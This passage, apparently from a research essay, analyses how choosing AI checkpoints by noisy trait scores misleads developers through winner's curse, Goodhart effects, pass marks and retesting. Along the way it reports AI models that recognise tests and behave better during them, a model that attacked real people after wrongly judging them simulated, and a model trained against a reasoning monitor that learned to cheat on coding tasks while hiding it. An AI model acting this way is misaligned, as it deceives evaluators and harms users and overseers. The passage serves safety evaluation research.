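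Similarity between models can also reduce the overstatement if their scores tend to have the same errors. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, the higher estimate is too high 75% of the time, so choosing it overstates the option's value on average. If the errors always match, the two estimates are always equal, and the chosen one is right on average.

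Similar checkpoints that answer the same questions will often get the same ones wrong. An unusually hard set of questions lowers all their scores, so most of that error cancels when they are compared. If every pair of candidates has errors with correlation ρ, the overstatement among equally good candidates is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, it would fall from 5.6 points to 2.8. But sampling noise is independent for each checkpoint, however similar they are, so it does not cancel. Choosing among similar checkpoints therefore works worst when they hardly differ in the trait and most of the error comes from chance in their answers.

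### Checkpoints chosen on 36 questions

A case from reinforcement learning shows how large the drop can be. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters to answer factual questions by searching Wikipedia. At first, Verma chose checkpoints by their accuracy on about 36 questions from each of several collections. The best checkpoint, at step 750, scored 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions from each, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%, about 11 and 7 points lower, and some neighboring checkpoints changed places in the ranking.

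At an accuracy near 50%, the 95% range for random error is about 16 points either way on a 36-question test and 4.4 points on a 500-question test. Verma had based the choice on gaps between neighboring checkpoints, but those gaps were smaller than the short test's error. Verma describes choosing this way as "closer to a coin flip than a measurement".

These drops are about as large as the winner's curse would produce. For a model that scores 66.7% on 36 questions, the SD of the random error is about 8 points, so the score fell by 1.4 SDs on TriviaQA and 0.8 SDs on Natural Questions. If all the checkpoints had been equally good, the winner's score would have been too high by an average of 1.16 SDs with five checkpoints and 1.54 SDs with ten.

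Luck may not explain all of the drop in scores. Verma's two sets of results from 500-question tests give different averages across the collections for the same model (30.8% and 23.1%). The two runs may have differed in the choice of questions, the way the software extracted the answers, the state of the search tool or other details. A similar change between the short test and the long one could also have lowered the scores. But the version that had led its family on the short test remained the best in both sets.

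More importantly, Verma could no longer claim that the model beat a published agent of about 7 billion parameters, which had scored 65.6% on TriviaQA. The model appeared to beat that agent on 36 questions, but was 10 points behind it on 500.

McLatchie and Vehtari (2023), in *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics*, tested the effect of N in a more controlled setting. Their candidates were regression models, which are equations that predict one quantity from others. They simulated data sets of 100 observations in which none of the predictors had a real effect. They then compared a baseline that used no predictor with models that each used one, and recorded how much the best of these models seemed to improve on the baseline. Over 100 repetitions, the average apparent improvement closely matched the prediction from order statistics. It grew quickly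 as the number of models rose to about ten, and more slowly after that.

In another simulation, one predictor did have a real effect. The overstatement was negligible with two models to compare, but with 100 it was too large to ignore until the effect was fairly strong (a coefficient of about 0.3, on a scale where 1 would mean perfect prediction).

McLatchie and Vehtari turn this into a rule of thumb. They multiply the SD of the apparent differences by a deliberately slight overestimate of k(N), which is 1.96 for 20 models and 2.58 for 100. If the best model's advantage is smaller than the result, they treat the candidates as practically equivalent. For the 20 honesty scores, the threshold is about 7.1 points, so the rule would treat the average winner, with its lead of 6.7, as equivalent to the rest, even though it really is 2.1 points better than average. Because the SD comes from the scores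 themselves, the rule can't distinguish a pool with modest real differences from a pool with none. A lead above the threshold is therefore better evidence that one candidate is exceptional than a lead below it is that all are equal.

Verma counted correct answers, and McLatchie and Vehtari measured how well equations predict new data, so neither work measured traits. The arithmetic should also apply to a test of honesty or warmth, since it depends only on the distributions of true levels and error. The effect may be a different size, though, because there is little evidence of how much sibling checkpoints differ in such traits.

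### Whether to choose the top scorer anyway

Scott Garrabrant, who helped devise the four-part classification of Goodhart's law, accepts that the top score will be too high but still recommends choosing the top scorer. If random error is the only problem, a candidate with a higher score has a higher expected true level. In the worked example, correcting for luck means multiplying every checkpoint's lead by 0.31, which shrinks the gaps between scores but keeps their order. The best of 20 is on average 2.1 points more honest than a checkpoint picked at random, and no other way of using those 20 scores would do better. But the developer would be wrong to announce that the model's honesty is 76.7.

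*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same distinction. Moving each score towards typical values to allow for noise removes the predictable disappointment. It doesn't necessarily lead to a better choice, because the adjusted scores contain no more information about the candidates than the raw scores do.

In the example's pool, the regressional effect makes the developer's claims about the chosen model less accurate, but the choice is still sound. This depends on several conditions that real pools often don't meet.

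The checkpoint with the highest score may not be the best choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose true levels have a mean of 70 and an SD of 2. Checkpoint C scores 76 with an error SD of 3, and checkpoint D scores 74 with an error SD of 1. C's score has a reliability of 0.31, which gives an expected true level of 71.8. D's has a reliability of 0.8, which gives 73.2, so D is the better choice despite its lower score. Ranking by raw scores favors candidates with noisy scores because they are more likely to get extreme results.

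Noise can differ between candidates because one took a shorter test, but it can also differ when they take the same test. If a test counts how often a model gives in to a mistaken user over 100 conversations, the error SD is 5 percentage points for a model that gives in half the time and 2.2 for one that gives in 5% of the time. A model whose answers vary a lot from sample to sample will also have a noisier average than one that nearly always answers the same way.

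Even if every score is equally noisy, the top scorer may not be the best bet when the errors have an unusual shape. Demski and Garrabrant imagine true values with an SD of 1 and a measurement that is always wrong by exactly 10, with equal chances of being too high or too low. A score near +10 must be 10 too high and a score near −10 must be 10 too low, so anybody who knows how the error works can remove it almost completely. Somebody who picks the highest raw score gets only the best of the half whose scores were too high. In a pool of 20, that pick is truly about 1.5 SDs above average, compared with 1.9 for somebody who corrects the scores first. No trait test has errors this tidy, but the top scorer is the best bet only if expected true levels keep rising with the score, and they may not among candidates with large persistent errors.

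The candidates must also come from a single population. If checkpoints made with an experimental recipe average 66 and those made with the standard recipe average 70, the developer should move each score towards its own group's average. With the same SDs as before, an experimental checkpoint that scores 75 has an expected true level of 68.8 and a standard one that scores 74 has an expected true level of 71.2, so the lower scorer is again the better choice.

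The overstated score can lead a developer to make a bad release decision even after picking the right checkpoint from the pool. Suppose the developer already has a model in service and knows from long use that its true honesty level is 73. The best of the 20 new checkpoints scores 76.7, which looks like an improvement of 3.7 points. But its expected true level is 72.1, so replacing the old model would on average make users slightly worse off.

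## When high scorers are a different kind of model

Choosing the top scorer makes sense as long as a higher score means a higher expected true level of the trait. This relationship can break down, a problem called extremal Goodhart, if a few candidates score high for a reason other than the trait. They may be so rare that a developer who studies a handful of ordinary candidates never sees one, yet still make up most of the candidates at the very top.

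### A pool with two kinds of checkpoint

This hypothetical pool extends the earlier example of an honesty test. Ordinary checkpoints make up 95% of it, and their scores have the same SD (3.6 points) and reliability (0.31) as before. The other 5% are test-aware, meaning they recognize the test and behave better during it. In real use, they are on average 6 points less honest than the ordinary checkpoints. Recognizing the test adds 12 points to their scores, so they score 6 points higher on average. Their true levels and random errors vary as much as those of the ordinary checkpoints.

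Suppose a checkpoint scores 8 points above the ordinary average. Bayes' rule gives the odds that it is test-aware. Before the test, the odds are 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule multiplies them by how much more often test-aware checkpoints get this score than ordinary ones do. For a score s points above the ordinary average, this factor is the ratio of the heights of two normal curves, both with a variance of 13, one centered on 6 and the other on 0:

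exp[(s² − (s − 6)²) / (2 × 13)] = exp[(6s − 18) / 13]

When s is 8, the factor is about 10. The odds become 10 to 19, which is a probability of 35%.

The expected true level is then a weighted average. An ordinary checkpoint with this score has an expected true lead of 0.31 × 8, or 2.5 points. A test-aware one starts from −6 and has beaten its own group's average by only 2 points, so its expected true level is −6 + 0.31 × 2, or −5.4. Weighting these by 65% and 35% gives −0.3. The same calculation at other scores gives:

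| Score above the ordinary average | Share that is test-aware | Expected true level | Expected true level if all were ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | −0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 8% | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| 8 | 35% | −0.3 | +2.5 |
| 12 | 77% | −2.4 | +3.7 |

The expected true level rises with the score until about 4.5 points above the ordinary average, then falls. A developer choosing between checkpoints that scored 4 and 12 points above that average should take the lower scorer.

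Comparing more checkpoints makes a test-aware winner more likely. A pool of 20 contains at least one test-aware checkpoint with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and a pool of 100 with a probability of 99%. A larger pool also tends to have a higher winning score, and high scores are where the test-aware checkpoints are concentrated. In this table, both leads are measured from the ordinary average:

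| Checkpoints compared | Chance that a test-aware one wins | Winner's measured lead | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 4.8 | +0.2 |
| 20 | 35% | 7.8 | −0.4 |
| 100 | 63% | 10.7 | −1.6 |

Without the test-aware checkpoints, the true leads would be 1.3, 2.1 and 2.8 points. With them, the top scorer of 20 is about as honest as a random checkpoint, which averages −0.3, and the top scorer of 100 is clearly worse. As in the regressional case, a larger pool makes the score more misleading, but here it also makes the choice worse instead of better.

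Retesting the top scorer corrects only for luck. A checkpoint that scored 12 points above the ordinary average would score about 6.9 points above it on a new version of the test, but its expected true level is 2.4 points below that average. A study of whether the test predicts behavior might not reveal the problem either, because scores and true levels still correlate positively across the whole pool, at 0.25 compared with 0.55 among the ordinary checkpoints alone.

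These results depend heavily on how common the test-aware checkpoints are. If they made up 1% of candidates instead of 5%, their share at 12 points above would be 39%, and the expected true level there would be +0.6. The results also require that only some candidates be test-aware. If every checkpoint gained the same 12 points, the error would be shared and wouldn't affect the ranking. Neighboring checkpoints from one run are probably alike in this respect, so the risk should be larger among variants with different recipes, or in a run where the ability to recognize the test appears partway through.

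### Heavy and light tails

A similar problem can arise even in a pool without a separate group of unusual candidates like the one in the example. Whether it does depends on the tail of the error's distribution, which describes how quickly larger errors become rarer. With a normal distribution, fewer than 1% of the errors that exceed 4 SDs also exceed 5 SDs. If the chance of an error larger than x instead falls in proportion to 1/x³, about half do. Mathematicians call a tail heavy if it shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light otherwise.

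*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) is mainly about reinforcement learning, but two of its theorems describe selection by a pass mark. A candidate's score is the sum of its true value V and an error X. The developer keeps every candidate that scores at least t, then raises t further and further. Both theorems assume that V and X are independent.

- If X has a heavy tail and V has a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the candidates that pass eventually falls back to the average of the whole pool. (The theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than a heavy tail, called subexponentiality, which most familiar heavy-tailed distributions meet.)
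- If the tail of X is lighter than any exponential, as a normal tail is, and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the candidates that pass rises without limit.

The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high score. With normal distributions, each further point of error is much less likely than the one before, so a very high score usually combines a good true value with a lucky error. When errors have a heavy tail, one enormous error is more likely than a moderately large error together with a very good true value. The candidates that pass a high mark therefore have enormous errors and average true values. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, although in their model selection is useless rather than harmful.

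Random error in a trait score is unlikely to have a heavy tail, because each item contributes a limited amount and the average of many independent items is close to normal. Persistent error is more worrying because it doesn't average out, and a few candidates may have much more of it than the rest.

There is little direct evidence about how the error is distributed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which grade answers during training much as a judge model does during a test. The grades of 16,000 short texts written by a chat model were roughly normal. The results for a sample of random text were ambiguous, but they found no clear sign of a heavy tail. However, this evidence is about the grades of individual texts, and a developer needs to know how errors are distributed among candidate models. With 20 candidates, nobody could estimate the tail from the scores alone.

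El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also treat a score as the sum of true value and error, and ask whether the score still correlates with the true value among the top scorers. They call Goodhart's law weak if stricter selection becomes useless and strong if it becomes harmful. For normal distributions with independent error, they find only a very weak form, in which the correlation among the top scorers shrinks towards zero extremely slowly.

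El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the strong form of Goodhart's law when true values lie between 0 and 1 and the error has a heavy, power-law tail. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the selected models first rises, then drops back towards the average of the whole pool. Even with a correlation of 0.99 between score and true value, they estimate that keeping fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive. A high correlation is therefore not enough to make strict selection safe, though the 14% figure applies to this heavy-tailed case and isn't a general limit on how selective a developer should be.

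### When worse candidates have larger errors

In the pool with test-aware checkpoints, the error depends on the trait because less honest checkpoints gain more from the test. These theorems rely most on the assumption that error and trait are independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worst case without that assumption. The error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the true value, but it has a heavier tail for worse candidates, so they get enormous errors slightly more often. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value of the chosen candidates falls without limit. A developer would not detect this problem by checking whether the test was unbiased and equally noisy for good and bad candidates.

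Light tails don't guarantee safety either if errors depend on the trait. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a test that has a large normal error for candidates within 1 SD of the average true value and no error for the others. An exceptional candidate then scores its true value, and with strict enough selection it loses to ordinary candidates whose errors happen to be large and positive. Almost none of the winners are more than 1 SD better than average. If every candidate's error came from the same wide normal distribution, stricter selection would keep improving the choice, so making the test more accurate for the best candidates makes the selection worse.

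The effect can also be gradual. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider normal true values and errors that are correlated with each other. Let a be the variance of the true levels, b the variance of the errors and c the covariance between them, which is negative if candidates with less of the trait gain more from the test. Among high scorers, the result is approximately

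expected true lead = (a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × measured lead

If c is zero, the fraction is the reliability, r, as before. For the sibling checkpoints, where a is 4 and b is 9, the fraction falls from 0.31 when c is zero to 0.14 when c is −3. If c is below −4, which means the correlation between honesty and error is below −0.67, the fraction is negative, and a higher score predicts a lower true level.

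Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true levels vary more than errors do, which makes a negative fraction impossible. They call the result benign because the true value keeps rising with the score, even though the two become less correlated among the top scorers. The sibling checkpoints' true levels don't vary more than their errors, so the fraction could turn negative for them, but only if much of their error were persistent and closely tied to dishonesty.

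Majka and El-Mhamdi also analyze a heavy-tailed case in which the candidates with the lowest true values tend to have the largest errors. Selecting for high scores then drives the true value towards its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's tail is less heavy, because a larger share of the large errors comes from the worst candidates.

These results all describe selection as it becomes infinitely strict, so they can be a poor guide to choosing from a pool of 20. In the example with test-aware checkpoints, every distribution is normal, and the expected true level eventually rises again as scores become extremely high. But it returns to the ordinary average only at a score of 95.5, which is 25.5 points above the ordinary checkpoints' average of 70. About one test-aware checkpoint in 30 million would score that high, and practically no ordinary one would. At the scores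 a developer will actually see, a higher score often predicts a lower true level.

### What a ceiling does

Most trait scores have a maximum. A model can't refuse to flatter in more than 100% of conversations, and a judge that grades from 1 to 10 can't give an 11. A maximum prevents infinitely large errors, so strictly speaking these scores can't have a heavy tail, but errors of 12 points are enough to cause the problem.

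A ceiling also hides real differences between the best candidates. If a test is easy enough for a fairly honest model to pass every item, a much more honest model gets the same perfect score, and a test-aware model may too. In the example, suppose the scale ends 8 points above the ordinary average, and every checkpoint that would have scored higher gets the maximum. Test-aware checkpoints would make up 53% of the perfect scores, and the checkpoints tied at the top would be, on average, 1.2 points less honest than the ordinary average.

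Psychologists see the same pattern in personality questionnaires. *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data* explains that faking harms comparisons because scores have a limit and people raise theirs by different amounts. Inflated scores therefore pile up near the maximum. *A Meta-Analysis of the Faking Resistance of Forced-Choice Personality Inventories* describes the main effects of faking as a higher average and a smaller spread, with some loss of reliability. A developer who sees many candidates close to the maximum should suspect the test before concluding that all of them are excellent.

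### Accurate on average and wrong at the top

Developers can't avoid these problems just by using a test that has proved accurate on average. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows why. It studies decisions such as which treatment to give a patient or which city to send a refugee to, where analysts fit a statistical model to past data, choose the option it rates highest and report the benefit it predicts.

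Their simplest construction has one setting, t, which ranges from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a peak just below t = 1, then drops to zero at t = 1. The analysts have unlimited data, spread evenly over all the settings, and fit a straight line through zero. If the peak is 100, at t = 0.99, the fitted line is off by at most 1.5 for every setting up to the peak. Its root-mean-square error over the whole range, a measure of typical error, is 5.8. But the line keeps rising, so the analysts choose t = 1, where the line predicts 99.5 and the true outcome is zero.

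The setting could stand for how strongly a training recipe pushes a model to contradict mistaken users. Raising it might make the model more honest until, at the extreme, the model contradicts everybody, like the contrary checkpoint described earlier. A developer who had checked the test on moderate recipes would find that it predicted behavior closely, and would then choose the one recipe where its prediction fails.

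Refitting the line on a second set of data doesn't help, because it gives the same line. In the ordinary winner's curse, by contrast, the lucky error shows up in fresh data. Bastani and colleagues also tested a realistic case, simulating refugees and cities so that no assignment could beat a random one. The standard method still produced estimated employment gains of around 60%. They also reviewed 55 papers from one management journal that reported improvements of this kind, and all but two used the same method.

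Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that the sudden drop from 100 to zero is artificial. They argue that the example needs it only because it has a single setting, and that when options differ in many ways, there is much more room for a small region where predictions are badly wrong. Language models differ in a great many ways, so the argument should apply to them, but it doesn't show how often a real pool includes a candidate from such a region.

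### What could set a high scorer apart

Test awareness could cause the wrong candidate to score highest. A model might recognize a test by an implausible scenario or a simulated user. Two of the persistent errors described earlier could have the same effect: a style the judge likes, such as the long answers in Anand's data, and a habit of agreeing with favorable questionnaire items.

A developer can check a model's answers for a favored style or a habit of agreeing by comparing lengths or adding reverse-keyed items. Test recognition is harder to detect because a model can recognize a test without saying so, and there is now a good deal of evidence that recent models recognize tests.

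Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested while it went through scenarios designed to reveal misaligned behavior. In some scenarios, the model then misbehaved more often. This suggests that recognizing the test had improved some of its results, although suppressing a representation may also disturb other parts of a model's behavior.

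Later models seem to recognize tests more often. In the audit figures that cheema discusses, the rate is 32% for Claude Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and, as mentioned earlier, 43% for Mythos 5.2. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The 43% and 96% figures measure different things, since a model can consider the possibility and still act as it would have anyway. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (2026) also reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated.

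None of these percentages shows how large the error in a score is. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic reports how often Mythos 5.2 recognizes tests but gives little or no estimate of how recognizing them changes its behavior, or even whether it then behaves better or worse.

Believing that it is in a test can also make a model behave worse. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test run by AISI, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that other people rely on) against real people who had no part in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in simulated replays of the situation, the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would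 harm real people. For a model like this, believing that it is in a test could lower its safety score, an error of the opposite sign from the one in the example.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Good behavior is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both AISI and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. It also reports that they disagree about whether newer models did better because training had improved them or because they were more aware of the evaluation. A higher score is compatible with both explanations, and a developer has the same difficulty interpreting a top-scoring checkpoint.

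This evidence shows that an ingredient of extremal Goodhart exists in current models, but not that selecting among checkpoints produced it. Test recognition may instead increase as models become more capable, and repeated rounds of testing and adjustment could also encourage it. All the comparisons are between released models, so they don't show how much checkpoints from the same training run differ.

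### Fakers among job applicants

Nobody appears to have measured how the share of test-aware models changes towards the top of a pool. Industrial psychologists have measured something similar in hiring, where employers rank applicants by personality scores and some exaggerate. A survey cited in the work on faking in questionnaire data estimated, using a method that protects respondents' anonymity, that 32% of US job applicants exaggerate their good qualities. Because the others don't, faking changes the applicants' ranking as well as their average score.

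*The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions* (Rosse, Stecher and colleagues, 1998) compared 197 job applicants with 73 current employees at a property management firm at a Colorado ski resort. Most of the applicants wanted seasonal jobs, such as housekeeper or front desk clerk. Everyone completed a personality questionnaire that included a scale designed to detect deliberate faking. The employees knew their managers would not see their answers. Applicants averaged about 1.1 SDs higher than employees on the faking scale, and 13% of them scored at least 3 SDs above the employees' average.

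Rosse and colleagues then ranked the 162 applicants with complete data by conscientiousness, the trait that best predicts job performance, and counted how many of these extreme scorers an employer would hire from the top of the list:

| Share of applicants hired | Number hired | Extreme scorers on the faking scale | Their share of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 162 | 21 | 13% |
| 50% | 81 | 19 | 23% |
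| 20% | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| 10% | 16 | 9 | 56% |
| 5% | 8 | 7 | 88% |

An employer who took only the top eight would have hired seven probable fakers. When Rosse and colleagues subtracted each applicant's faking score from the conscientiousness score, four of the top eight were still extreme scorers. The smallest groups are too small for precise percentages, and an unusually virtuous applicant might honestly give answers that look like faking. The study also didn't follow the applicants into the job, so it doesn't show whether the top scorers would have done the job badly.

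*Faking and Selection* (Mueller-Hanson, Heggestad and Thornton, 2003) describes an experiment that also measured performance. Participants took a test of achievement motivation, some with an incentive to look good, and then performed a task. Scores predicted performance less accurately in the group with the incentive, especially among high scorers. When only a small fraction of participants would be selected, people from that group were more likely to be chosen, and they performed worse than those without the incentive.

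Other evidence suggests that faking does little harm. Rosse and colleagues cite several studies in which correcting scores for faking did not significantly improve their correlation with job performance. They also cite a meta-analysis by Ones and colleagues, in which scores for socially desirable answering correlated at 0.01 with job performance. If fakers are about as good at their jobs as anyone else, hiring many of them may not matter much.

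Rosse and colleagues reply that a correlation over all applicants hardly changes when the order changes only among the few at the top. Similarly, the invented pool of checkpoints has a positive correlation overall, but its top group is worse than average. However, the near-zero correlation between faking and performance in hiring doesn't match the example's most damaging assumption, that candidates with inflated scores are truly worse. If test-aware checkpoints were as honest as ordinary ones, choosing them would leave users no better or worse off.

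Psychologists still disagree about whether faking matters. *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests* (Tett and Simonet, 2021) describes one camp that regards it as error and another that regards it as a useful social skill. The second camp argues that somebody who can put on a cheerful face for a questionnaire can also do so for customers. It also cites Hogan and colleagues (2007), who retested rejected applicants after six months and found that their scores had hardly risen. They concluded that people present themselves consistently, so faking doesn't matter. But the applicants wanted a job both times, and somebody who exaggerated by the same amount each time would also get the same score twice, as a test-aware checkpoint does.

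Tett and Simonet side with the first camp, because a test that rewards faking no longer measures the intended trait. For choosing a language model, the answer depends on whether the behavior continues after release. If a model sounds as warm to real users as it did in the test, its warmth score is valid, however it learned to sound that way. But if its good behavior depends on recognizing a test, it may stop behaving that way when it recognizes that a conversation is real.

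## Pass marks, repeated attempts and the difference from training on the test

Developers sometimes judge a model against a standard instead of choosing the best candidate from a pool. OpenAI, for example, held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of a standard. A pass mark also favors models whose scores measurement error happened to raise, but how much the passing scores overstate the trait depends on how high the mark is, not on the number of candidates.

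### The average candidate that passes

In the running example, the honesty scores average 70 with an SD of 3.6 points, and their reliability is 0.31. Suppose the developer sets a pass mark of 73.6, which is 1 SD above the average, then tests one new checkpoint after another and releases the first to reach the mark. About 16% of checkpoints pass. Some of them score well above the mark, so their average is higher than the mark itself. If the mark is z SDs above the mean of a normal distribution, the average passing score is λ(z) SDs above the mean, where

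λ(z) = φ(z) / [1 − Φ(z)]

The top of the fraction is the height of the normal curve at the mark, and the bottom is the share of candidates that pass. Statisticians call λ(z) the inverse Mills ratio. As before, only a fraction r of the measured lead is real, so on average

overstatement = (1 − r) × SD of scores × λ(z)

| Pass mark | Share that passes | λ(z) | Measured lead | True lead | Overstatement |
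|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0 (the average) | 50% | 0.80 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| 73.6 (1 SD above) | 16% | 1.53 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 77.2 (2 SD above) | 2.3% | 2.37 | 8.6 | 2.6 | 5.9 |

Checkpoints that pass a mark of 73.6 have an average true level of 71.7. About one in seven of them have a true level at or above the mark.

The formula doesn't include the number of candidates. If each checkpoint is an independent draw from the same pool, the number of failures before one passes makes no difference, because the passing score is still a random draw from the scores above the mark. Failures do add testing time. The developer needs about 6 tests on average to get past a mark of 73.6 and 44 to get past 77.2. For the same average number of tests, taking the first checkpoint to pass works slightly better than choosing the best of a fixed number, because the developer stops when a good score appears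 and continues when none does. The first to pass the lower mark has a true lead of 1.7 points, compared with 1.4 for the best of 6.

Failures do matter if the developer is unsure of the pool's average. With a pass rate of 16%, twenty failures in a row happen only about 3% of the time, so a developer who sees them should suspect that the pool is worse than expected. If the pool's average is really 67, checkpoints that eventually pass the mark of 73.6 have an average true level of 69.5 instead of 71.7.

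Error shared by every checkpoint can also change how many pass a fixed mark. If a judge model grades them all 5 points too generously, the share that passes the mark of 73.6 rises from 16% to 65%.

### Testing the same checkpoint again

The result is very different if the developer retests a failed checkpoint instead of replacing it. A checkpoint with a 10% chance of passing each time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten attempts, but retesting does not make it more honest. If its true level is 70 and the random error has an SD of 3, a 10% chance corresponds to a pass mark of 73.8, and the score that finally passes averages 75.3, which is 5.3 points above the true level purely by luck.

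Passing is also weaker evidence of a high true level when checkpoints that fail can retake the test. With a pass mark of 73.6, a checkpoint whose true level is 72 passes a single test 30% of the time, and one whose true level is 68 passes 3% of the time, so the better checkpoint is almost ten times as likely to pass. With up to ten attempts each, their chances of passing rise to 97% and 27%, and the better checkpoint is less than four times as likely to pass.

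A developer might reword the system prompt, fix a minor bug or train for another few hundred steps, and then test again. If the change didn't affect the trait, this is in effect a retest of the same checkpoint. A developer could therefore run the same test ten times and report only the last result without realizing it, though few would do so knowingly. Keeping every score guards against this, because ten scores from the checkpoint in the example would average close to 70.

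By contrast, a checkpoint that fails because of a persistent error will probably fail every time, and one that passes because of such an error needs only one attempt.

### Gates on several traits

Developers usually care about several traits, and Anthropic's audit scores several dozen. Developers can combine the scores by averaging them. If four trait scores have independent errors with an SD of 3, their average has an error SD of 1.5. Whether this makes the comparison more reliable depends on how the traits are related. If the same checkpoints tend to be better on all four traits, averaging preserves the true differences, and reliability can rise from 0.31 to as much as 0.64. If the traits are unrelated, averaging shrinks the true differences as much as the errors, and reliability stays at 0.31.

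Averaging also lets a strength in one trait hide a failure in another. In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) avoid this by giving each requirement its own threshold. A model gets no extra credit for exceeding a threshold, so it can't make up for a safety failure by being exceptionally helpful. They also recommend holding some requirements out of training and checking whether the model meets those too.

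The formula for their simplest method calls for about 3,500 freshly drawn requirements, with ten test examples each, to estimate how much worse a model does on new requirements than on those used in training. With that many, the estimate is within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers a single model chosen before the evaluation. A developer who tests 20 candidates and keeps the best would need about 5,900 requirements for a guarantee that covers all 20 at once.

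Separate gates also reject many good candidates when the tests are noisy. If a checkpoint's true level is 3 points above the pass mark on every trait, and the tests have independent random errors with an SD of 3, it passes any one gate 84% of the time, but all of four gates only 50% of the time and all of ten only 18%. A developer with a good model and a long list of gates will therefore be under pressure to retest it or lower the marks.

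An error common to all the tests has the opposite effect, because it helps a candidate pass every gate. Socially desirable answering could cause such an error on questionnaires, and test awareness could cause one on behavioral tests. In the earlier pool, the 5% of checkpoints that recognized the test scored 6 points higher on average than the others, although they were less honest in real use. Suppose they have the same advantage on four different traits, the scores are otherwise independent, and each pass mark is at the ordinary checkpoints' average. An ordinary checkpoint then has a 50% chance of passing one gate and a 6% chance of passing all four, while a test-aware one has a 95% chance of passing one and an 82% chance of passing all four. Test-aware checkpoints, which the developer most wants to exclude, therefore make up 9% of those that pass one gate and 41% of those that pass all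 four.

### Rejecting models and training them to pass

If selection can favor models that beat the test, a developer may wonder whether it is any safer than training on the test. Matt MacDermott argued in 2025 that the two are different in kind. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a review of the wider dispute, summarizes the argument. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.)

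MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, of which only 10% produce an aligned model. The developer has an alignment test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. However, any misaligned model that fails the test needs only a small change in its weights to pass.

The developer could penalize the model during training whenever it fails the test. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is then a small change that makes the model pass without making it aligned. Misaligned models learn to pass and stay misaligned, so about 10% of the models that pass are aligned, the same as the base rate.

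Alternatively, the developer could save the test for the end of training, throw away any model that fails and start again with another idea from the list. Out of 100 models, 9 of the 10 aligned ones and 9 of the 90 misaligned ones pass, so half of the models that pass are aligned. Training never used the test, so there is no reason to expect that it made misaligned models more likely to pass.

This strategy is expensive, because only 18 of the 100 models pass and the developer needs five or six complete training runs on average. It also works only if the ideas and the test are decent. MacDermott concedes that if 1% of the ideas work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, 2% of the models that pass are aligned.

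Critics of the argument reply that training on a test can also make models better. Bayes' rule shows what has to be compared:

odds that a model that passed is aligned = [P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)] × odds that a model is aligned before the test

In MacDermott's example, the ratio in brackets is 9 and the odds before the test are 1 to 9, so a model that passes has even odds of being aligned. Training on the test probably lowers the ratio, but it may raise the odds before the test. Even if the ratio fell to 1, making the test useless, training on it would be the better strategy as long as more than 50% of the trained models were aligned. If the ratio fell only to 3, training would need to raise the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 25%.

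The reply is right that MacDermott's conclusion doesn't follow for every test. The 10% figure for training assumes that beating the test is easy and becoming aligned is hard, which experiments suggest is true of some tests but not others. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an OpenAI experiment in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning learned to cheat on coding tasks without revealing this in its reasoning. The review also describes work in which models trained against a weak lie detector learned to evade it, while those trained against a strong one became more honest. It concludes that developers should probably use some tests in training and keep others for evaluation, since a test is much less informative about a model trained to pass it.

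MacDermott's figure for selection treats the attempts as independent, but ideas from the same research community may well succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fifth of the ideas on the list work and a 50% chance that none do. The average base rate is still 10%, and a model that passes on the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But a model that passes after ten failures has only a 19% chance, because ten failures make it more likely that none of the ideas work. A developer who keeps trying until a model passes will end up with an aligned one 35% of the time, since even a list with no working ideas eventually produces a model that passes.

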